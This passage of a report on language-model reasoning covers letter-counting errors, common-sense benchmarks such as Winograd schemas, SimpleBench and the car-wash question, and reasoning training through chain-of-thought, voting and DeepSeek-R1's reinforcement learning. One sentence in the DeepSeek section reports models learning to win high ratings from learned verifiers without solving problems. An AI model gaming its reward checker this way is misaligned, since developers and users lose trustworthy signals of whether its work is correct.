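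CharBench has the opposite weakness, because its strings have only four to ten characters. The number of tokens therefore can't vary much, and a narrow range can hide a real effect. The studies also used different models, with Uzan and Pinter testing GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and Larni and colleagues testing open models released up to 2026.

Tokens seem to hurt most when the answer depends on position or length. When the question is how often a letter occurs, the number of repeats predicts errors better. Tokens still contribute to those errors, because a model that receives tokens has to recall the letters in them.

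### Correct counts inside wrong answers

If models encode which letters a word contains, they might also encode the count, even when they answer wrongly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the count in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models completed sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is" with a single token. The right answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most of the models did little better. Most versions of Qwen and Gemma without chat training answered 1 nearly every time, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

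A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of values for every token. Datta and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the letter count from these values, and tested them only on words not seen in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. In the Qwen model they examined most closely, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information had apparently been lost by that point.

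More of the information about the correct count was lost in the last layers. The researchers converted the values at each layer into the answer the model would have given at that point. In the final layers, probability moved away from the correct count and towards the model's usual guess. In Qwen, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30% on average. The larger models and those with chat training showed the same pattern.

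The study does not prove that these models count correctly and then discard the result, because a probe can combine scattered information about a word's spelling that the model itself never puts together. The measurements of the last layers come from about 100 cases in which the model was wrong, so they help locate where a correct count is lost but can't show how often this happens. All of the models were also much smaller than GPT-4o.

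### Why writing the letters out helps

When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter becomes a separate token that it can then read. It can also write a running total, with 1 after the first r, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Each step then requires only the next letter and the last total. Without the written steps, the model has to recall all the letters and count the r's in one pass through its layers.

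This also explains why the single letters in Xu and Ma's experiment did not help by themselves. The model no longer had to recall the spelling, but it still had to count in a single step. When GPT-4o could reason before answering, it solved all four of their word tasks perfectly. Models trained to write code also succeeded when Xu and Ma asked them for a Python program, because the program did the counting.

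Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, offer a simple mathematical account of the difference. Their models counted records scattered through long texts rather than letters, but the two problems have a similar form. A model that answers at once behaves roughly as if it estimated the total. Suppose that the true count is N and that the estimate has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation Nσ, so that larger counts are harder to estimate. The answer is right when the estimate rounds to N, which happens with probability

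2Φ(1/(2Nσ)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A model that lists the items one by one has to get N steps right instead. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − γ)^N.

With invented values of σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the estimating model is right 90% of the time for three items, 38% for ten and 20% for twenty. The model that counts in steps is right 97% of the time for three items, 90% for ten and 82% for twenty.

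The actual results show the same contrast. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of twelve models without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. With reasoning, accuracy stayed high over a much wider range of counts. The formula for counting in steps, with an added constant failure rate, predicted results for new counts fairly well, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The formula for estimating was typically off by 15.2 points, so it is only a rough description. Neither fit proves that the models work this way.

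Counting step by step helps only if each step is reliable and the model is allowed enough output to finish. When the researchers placed a single record in a text of 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 runs without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In most of the failures with reasoning, the model reached its output limit before answering.

### What reasoning did for newer models

The most recent direct test of letter counting was a preliminary check in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI shopping agents. Six models each answered five questions, 100 times per question with reasoning off and 100 times with high reasoning. Two questions were about the number of r's and the number of w's in "raspberry". The other three used invented words, and the models had to count the w's in "waspbewwy",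 the s's in "laspbelly" and the b's in "baspbebbby". Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, high reasoning | Visible answers that spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
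| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the difference between companies comes from how often their models spelled out the word (last column). With reasoning off, the two Claude models still went through the letters in nearly all their visible answers and made no mistakes, while OpenAI's two models usually replied with one short sentence instead. Other factors matter too, since GPT-5.4 rarely spelled out the word but still scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

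The four models from OpenAI and Google did little extra work, using a median of 65 to 284 reasoning tokens per question. But the researchers repeated only five questions, so the 99.3% figure does not estimate accuracy on English words in general. Nearly all the remaining errors involved one invented word, "waspbewwy". GPT-5.4-mini still miscounted its w's in 19 of 100 tries with high reasoning.

### Which answers may be memorised

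A correct answer to the strawberry question is now weak evidence of a new model's ability. So many people have discussed the question online that the answer is probably in every recent model's training data. Some researchers also include the answer in their prompts by accident. Fu and colleagues, for example, used "strawberry", with its three r's, as their worked example. This has little effect on a test of 10,000 words, but it would invalidate a test of "strawberry" alone.

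Halimeh and colleagues included "raspberry" as a word whose answer models may have memorised. Memory may have helped some of the models with that word, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern of results. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly in 95 of 100 tries and the w's in "waspbewwy" in none. But it was also right in 99 tries for "laspbelly" and 90 for "baspbebbby", whose answers it can't have memorised. GPT-5.4-mini was right about the r's in "raspberry" only five times.

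### Relapses and remaining limits

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users posted conversations in which ChatGPT again miscounted letters, finding three b's in "blueberry", which has two. ChatGPT had begun to route each question automatically to either a fast model or one that reasons first. A question about a short word looks easy, so a router is likely to send it to the fast model. Such posts seldom show which model answered, and they don't show how often the error occurs. But the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off show that newer models can still miscount letters.

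Reasoning does not always help with letter-level tasks, and its effect can depend on details of the prompt. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings read the same forwards and backwards. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 95.2% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. Without examples, it scored 91.9% with reasoning off and 95.5% with it on.

Larni and colleagues found a more serious limit with their hardest task, in which a model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions and must return the text between them. They tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With four examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored highest, at 6.75%, and no other model exceeded 0.5%.

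The formula for counting in steps suggests why this task is so much harder than counting letters in "strawberry". The English documents averaged about 2,100 characters, so finding a position near the middle means counting about 1,000 of them. Even at one error per thousand steps, the chance of reaching that position without a mistake is about 37%. The study did not include larger or closed models, which may do better. A short program can do the task without error, and Larni and colleagues recommend using one.

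## What happened to tests of common sense?

A model that miscounts letters may still understand what it reads, and researchers designed tests of common sense to measure that understanding more directly. Language models passed the standard tests between 2019 and 2024, failed simple puzzles that critics then wrote, and solved many of those puzzles by 2026. But a small change of wording could still make a leading model give absurd advice.

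Common sense long seemed the hard part of understanding language because writers leave out most of what a reader needs to know. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a famous example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know that officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence or because the applicants call for it.

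Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The rules excluded pairs that word association could solve. For example, a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. The tester also used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time, no better than guessing.

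At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. The best score on a standard set of 273 sentences had reached 72.5% by May 2019 and 90.1% by November, a score that *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls human-like. The 90.1% came from RoBERTa, a language model that Sakaguchi and colleagues had first trained on WinoGrande, their much larger set of similar questions.

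Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of those creators in 2011 that engineers would find narrow tricks for the test. RoBERTa's special training supports that view. GPT-3's results in 2020 weakened it a little, because the model scored almost as high without such training, although OpenAI found some of the schemas in its training data.

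### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

WinoGrande and HellaSwag, both from 2019, were larger tests that their makers had filtered to remove easy questions. Models took about four years to come close to human performance on them.

| Test | Best model at launch | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | People, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.1% | 77.7% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
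| HellaSwag | 47.3% | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

The launch scores come from models trained on each test's own questions, while the later models saw only some examples in the prompt. GPT-3 therefore made more progress on WinoGrande than the table suggests. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag but made about twice as many errors as people did on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* later found that models scored lower on reworded versions of WinoGrande's questions, an early sign that the scores depended partly on phrasing.

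The HellaSwag result is harder to interpret because of how Zellers and colleagues filtered the machine-written wrong endings. They repeatedly replaced the endings that a 2019 model could spot, until that model did poorly. A stronger model might still recognise the remaining wrong endings by their style, without knowing what usually happens next in the activity.

Two audits suggest that HellaSwag is a flawed test of common sense. In 2022 the data-labelling company Surge AI reported errors, including garbled text, in 36% of the questions it examined. Many of these errors must have left the intended answer recognisable, since a vote of five people still scored 95.6%. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) replaced the description of the activity with meaningless filler, and the models still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance on four options.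 So a high HellaSwag score is partly evidence of skill at recognising human writing.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

By 2024 some researchers suspected that high scores on standard tests were hiding basic weaknesses. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues tested this in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) with a question about one family. In one version, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the solver must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because he has the same six sisters plus Alice. The number of brothers doesn't matter. The most common mistake was to leave Alice out and give the number of sisters she has.

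Most of the models were right less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 64.9%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43.1%. Cohere's Command R+ never got the answer right, despite a high score on MMLU. These figures are averages over three kinds of prompt, one of which told the model to write only the answer, so they understate what the models could do when allowed to write out their reasoning.

The differences between versions of the question are more informative. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues ran at least 30 trials of each version, too many for chance to explain the difference. Taking the model's most frequent answer would not have helped with the harder version, because that answer was wrong.

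Control questions ruled out several simple explanations for the errors. When the researchers described the same family but asked how many girls it had in total, most models were right nearly every time. That question has the same answer, M + 1, and also requires counting Alice as a girl. The models could evidently parse the sentence and do the sum, but they often failed to take the brother's point of view. Adding the words "Alice is female" raised the average score, even though the question already referred to her as "she".

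The phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's subtitle overstates its results. When the better models answered correctly, their written steps were usually sound too. They had some ability to solve the problem but could not apply it reliably. Standard tests had not revealed this because they seldom repeat a question with different numbers.

Publishing the question also made it less useful as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a few weeks later and was almost always right on three of the four versions. It did much worse on a near-copy in which Alice has three sisters, her brother Bob has six brothers, and the solver must count Alice's brothers. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on the original question. To show that such training could produce this pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the question. It went from almost no right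 answers to nearly all right on most versions, but still did badly on the near-copy. The experiment doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Claude on the question.

### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved both the original question and the near-copy almost every time. It also solved a harder puzzle about cousins, which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus got right less than 20% of the time. One version asks how many cousins Alice has, given that she has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, three of whom are Alice and her siblings, so there are three cousins on that side. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces, who again include Alice and her siblings, so there are 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 cousins on his side and seven in all.

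The smaller o1-mini scored close to zero on the cousin puzzle, although OpenAI had reported that it beat o1-preview on contest mathematics. Reasoning training therefore did not help every model equally. The o1-preview model had limits too, and its success rate on a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on a single number in the puzzle. If each version had only 30 trials, some of that spread could be due to chance.

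A less formal test gave similar results. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist found that o1-preview solved every text puzzle from his earlier articles. It correctly answered, for example, that a car filled with helium will not float away and that 20 pairs of dice can't add up to 250. But when he described a grid of streets with two closures and asked for the shortest route between two corners, the model accounted for one closure and sent the driver through the other. It also proposed illegal chess moves in positions where the older GPT-4o usually found legal ones.

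### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests common sense with multiple-choice questions that involve space, time, social situations and trick wordings. In one public example, Beth puts ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the solver must say how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, but the numbers in the question can lead a solver to do arithmetic instead. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%. SimpleBench's team runs every model five times and averages the results.

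| System | Version or date | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 41.4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |
| Nine people | 2024 | 83.7% |

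The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. GPT-4o did no better than chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse, at 10.7%. A model can score below chance because the wrong options are tempting, which can lead it to choose them more often than random guessing would.

Reasoning training explains only part of the rise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. But the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, matched the reasoning model o1-preview. Another reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 18.1%, barely above chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, as they had on the questions about Alice.

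It is less certain that models have overtaken people. The test's creator, known as Philip, first claimed that even smart high-school students could score over 90%, but the measured baseline was 83.7%, from only nine people. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's page, each person answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers in all. Even if all nine were equally able, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

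Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, 2.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko. Tabbit lists 86.6% for Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro in September, but marks the figures as unverified. The Fable and GPT-6 scores are all within three points of the human average, which comes from nine volunteers. The best models are therefore about level with those volunteers, and the data can't show which group is ahead.

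### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, a question about a car wash spread online. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, even though he needed to bring the car to wash it.

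A larger trial tested 53 models on the question, and 42 wrongly chose walking on the first try, according to the Romanian site TechRider.ro's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the 11 that chose driving. So was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and much smaller model, while the newer GPT-5.1 failed. One try per model is too few to rank them. Two models from Perplexity gave the right answer for a bad reason, recommending driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

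*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested for this error by comparing the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer when the car wash was 100 metres away. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question. Even for the model with the smallest difference among those six, "walk" was on average about nine times as probable as "drive". The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability every time.

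The study then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. The preference for walking should fall with distance when the trip is for coffee, but distance should make no difference when it is for a car wash. In all seven models, the preference fell along the same S-shaped curve for both trips. The car wash only shifted the curve towards driving, so the models weighed the need for the car against the distance. This result applies to answers given without reasoning, and a model that first writes out what the trip is for may do better.

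The instructions that accompany a question can matter as much as the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question with three different prompts. When the prompt contained only STAR, a method for working through a situation, task, action and result, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials and in a further 100. When STAR was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials with one version and in none with another. With the first version, keyword matching found seven responses that mentioned the need to bring the car, but only two of them clearly recommended driving.

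*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 questions built around similar traps. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with many prices and distances included as distractions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%.

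These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them. The scoring is also strict. In a further 21.7% of its answers, GPT-5.5 pointed out the trap but still supplied the requested plan, which counted as a failure even though a user who read the warning might not have been misled. But in 32.4% of its answers, GPT-5.5 went along with the impossible task without objecting.

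Lack of knowledge does not explain most of the failures. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had answered wrongly could usually state it. For example, a model can state that a slotted spoon won't hold water but still calculate how many trips the spoon will take. Short instructions in the prompt also closed much of the gap.

### Right once or right every time

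The best models of late 2026 are far more reliable than those of 2022 on a single try at an ordinary text question. They are less reliable across several versions of the same question, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. This Google DeepMind test from November 2026 has 544 easy prompts, some with images. They form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

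The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a family of prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of an additional weakness, but it is closer to what matters to someone who relies on a model for many small decisions.

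Kelly and colleagues also chose questions where a failure would be surprising, so the test is probably harder than a random sample of everyday requests. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text.

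## How were models trained to reason, and what did it add?

The extra reasoning that helped models count letters and solve everyday puzzles came in two stages. In 2022 researchers raised scores sharply by having models write out their steps and then choosing the most common of several answers. From 2024 developers used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train models to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about one problem in ten, while o1, which the company had trained to reason this way, solved about three in four. Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using the ones it already has.

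### Writing out the steps

Testers usually show a model a few example questions with answers before the real question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps leading to each answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs also shows that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

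The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the usual prompt, the model answered 27. With the prompt that included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

Eight worked examples more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 56.5% with only these eight examples. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier scored 55% by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 7,500 problems and adding a verifier. The difference could easily be chance.

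Wei and colleagues then tested why the steps helped. If the benefit came only from extra computation, any extra tokens should help, so they had the models write a row of dots before answering. If the worked examples only helped the models recall relevant knowledge, the order should not matter, so they put the reasoning after the answer. Both versions did about as well as the usual prompt without reasoning steps. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K. The benefit apparently depended on writing the intermediate results in words before the answer.

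The researchers also read the reasoning behind 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, another Google model. The steps were sound in 48 of the correct answers, and 46% of the wrong ones contained only a small slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. Another attempt might therefore fix many of the failures.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

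### Taking a vote

A majority vote uses those near misses. Suppose a model answers the cafeteria question seven times. It gives 9 three times, 29 twice because it left out the apples that were used, 3 once because it left out those bought, and 49 once because it added all three numbers. Most of the answers are wrong, but in different ways, so the vote returns 9.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers to each question and chose the most common one. This raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a weak model, gained less, rising from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM also improved little on a common-sense test, from 79.0% to 80.7%.

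The researchers also tried giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability. After a correction for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain vote. PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so agreement among its answers was a better guide to correctness than the probability of any one of them.

### Training on mathematical text

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical content. They kept the formulas intact when cleaning the web pages. They built Minerva in three sizes.

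| Parameters | PaLM on MATH | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on the new text raised the largest model's score by about 25 points, and taking a vote among 64 answers added another 17. For the smaller models, the vote used 256 answers. Increasing model size alone had helped much less. The largest PaLM scored only slightly higher than GPT-2, a far smaller model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained specially for the test and that scored 6.9%. The smallest Minerva had about a sixtieth as many parameters as the largest PaLM but scored higher.

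The new text helped little on GSM8K's everyday word problems, raising the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Voting then raised it to 78.5%. PaLM could probably already read such problems but lacked the notation and methods of contest mathematics.

### Rewarding correct steps

By May 2023 a fine-tuned GPT-4 had reached 69.6% on MATH by taking a majority vote among its sampled answers. This method counts every answer equally, however bad the reasoning behind it. A verifier trained to rate solutions, like the one Cobbe and colleagues built, can do better if it recognises good solutions.

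*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes two ways to train a verifier. With outcome supervision, a program checks only the final answer of each training solution, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as good. With process supervision, people mark each step, and the verifier learns to predict their marks.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared the two methods by having verifiers pick the best of 500 solutions to each MATH problem. Process supervision did better at every amount of training data. The best system scored 78.2%, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025), a later paper on automated checking.

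The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of marking each step, because attempts at MATH problems probably reach the right answer by faulty reasoning unusually often. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter form of outcome supervision, in which a strong verifier judged each whole solution. This worked noticeably better than checking final answers, but not as well as marking the steps.

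Process supervision is expensive because people have to read every step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls reliable step labels the central challenge of the approach, and describes a method called Math-Shepherd that produces them automatically. Math-Shepherd stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed after step three but only one of eight after step four, step four gets a label of 0.125 and probably contains a mistake.

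### Training by trial and error

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and described its training only in general terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several solutions to a question with a known answer. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.
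3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the others in its group.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

The third step uses a quantity called the group-relative advantage. For solution i with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

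A correct solution changes the model more when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a model writes four solutions and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. If three of the four were correct, each correct solution would have an advantage of only about 0.6, and the wrong one would have about −1.7.

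If all four solutions are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns only from questions that it gets right only some of the time.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Comparing solutions within a group removes the need for this second model, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek's formula also limits how much one update can change the probability of a solution, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

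DeepSeek added a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but it did not reward the quality of individual steps. It avoided learned verifiers for reasoning questions because it had found that, in long training runs, models learned to get high ratings from them without solving the problem. Checking answers against a key gives less detailed feedback than process supervision, but it requires few resources and is much harder to fool.

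### How high o1 scored

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a large rise in scores on the 2024 AIME. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, an early version called o1-preview scored 44.6%, and o1 scored 74.4%. (The announcement's main text gives 12% for GPT-4o.) Voting among 64 answers raised o1 to 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems, but raised GPT-4o only to 13.4%, so voting could not make up for the lack of reasoning training.

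OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation the model used to answer. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by a similar factor. The charts don't give the actual amounts, so readers can't calculate how much computation a further gain would require.

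A programming contest showed how much a model's score can depend on choosing among its attempts. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many programs for each problem, and OpenAI's selection method chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Submitting programs at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so it could write gold-medal programs, but neither it nor the selection method could reliably identify them.

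### What the training changed

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. R1-Zero saw no worked solutions written by people during this stage. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that taking a vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%, one problem more than o1 solved with a vote.

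R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer, though the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then became common after about 8,000 of the 10,400 updates. At update 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, so part of the late gain came from letting the model write more.

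The rise from 15.6% exaggerates what reinforcement learning added, because a base model is poor at answering questions of any kind. A fairer comparison is with V3, a chat model DeepSeek trained from the same base with more conventional methods.

| Test | Kind of question | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH, 500 problems | Contest mathematics | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
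| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| CLUEWSC | Winograd schemas in Chinese | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.8% |

The gains were largest in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. From V3 to R1, the AIME score rose by 1.8 in log-odds and the MMLU score by only 0.2, so being near the ceiling doesn't fully explain MMLU's small gain in points. The gain on real software was small because testing a repair takes a long time and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

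R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the model intended for the public, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then used more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct solutions from an intermediate model. An early version scored only 59.0% on the AIME, below R1-Zero, but later stages made up the difference. The final R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and MATH, but worse on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese high-school mathematics Olympiad, where the score fell from 88.1% to 78.8%. R1 improved mainly in following instructions and writing answers that people prefer.

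### The cost of more computation

A company pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question. Sampling many answers is especially expensive, since 64 answers cost about 64 times as much as one.

| System | Test | One answer | Many answers | Number and method | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40, vote | 0.8 |
| Minerva | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64, vote | 0.7 |
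| GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 64, vote | 0.4 |
| o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% | 64, vote | 0.5 |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 64, vote | 0.5 |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 93% | 1,000, learned ranking | 1.5 |

A single answer from o1 scored almost 18 points higher than a vote among 64 answers from o1-preview, so training a better model can be much more effective than sampling repeatedly from a weaker one. But even one answer from a reasoning-trained model takes a lot of compute. The mathematics solutions that DeepSeek collected for R1's later training averaged about 6,100 tokens, while Minerva could write at most 512 per solution. According to DeepSeek, R1 used fewer tokens on simple questions than on hard ones, but still sometimes reasoned far longer than an easy question required.

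OpenAI's o3 raised both benchmark scores and the cost of achieving them. Its December 2024 preview scored about ten points above o1 on GPQA Diamond and solved about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems. Reaching its best ARC-AGI-1 score cost about $4,560 a task, or more than $450,000 for a 100-task test.

Training R1-Zero took a lot of computation. Each of its 10,400 updates used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. People didn't have to mark any of them, whereas process supervision had needed human judgements of individual steps. The new method needed only questions, an answer key and computers, and a large company could quickly get more of all three.

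### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

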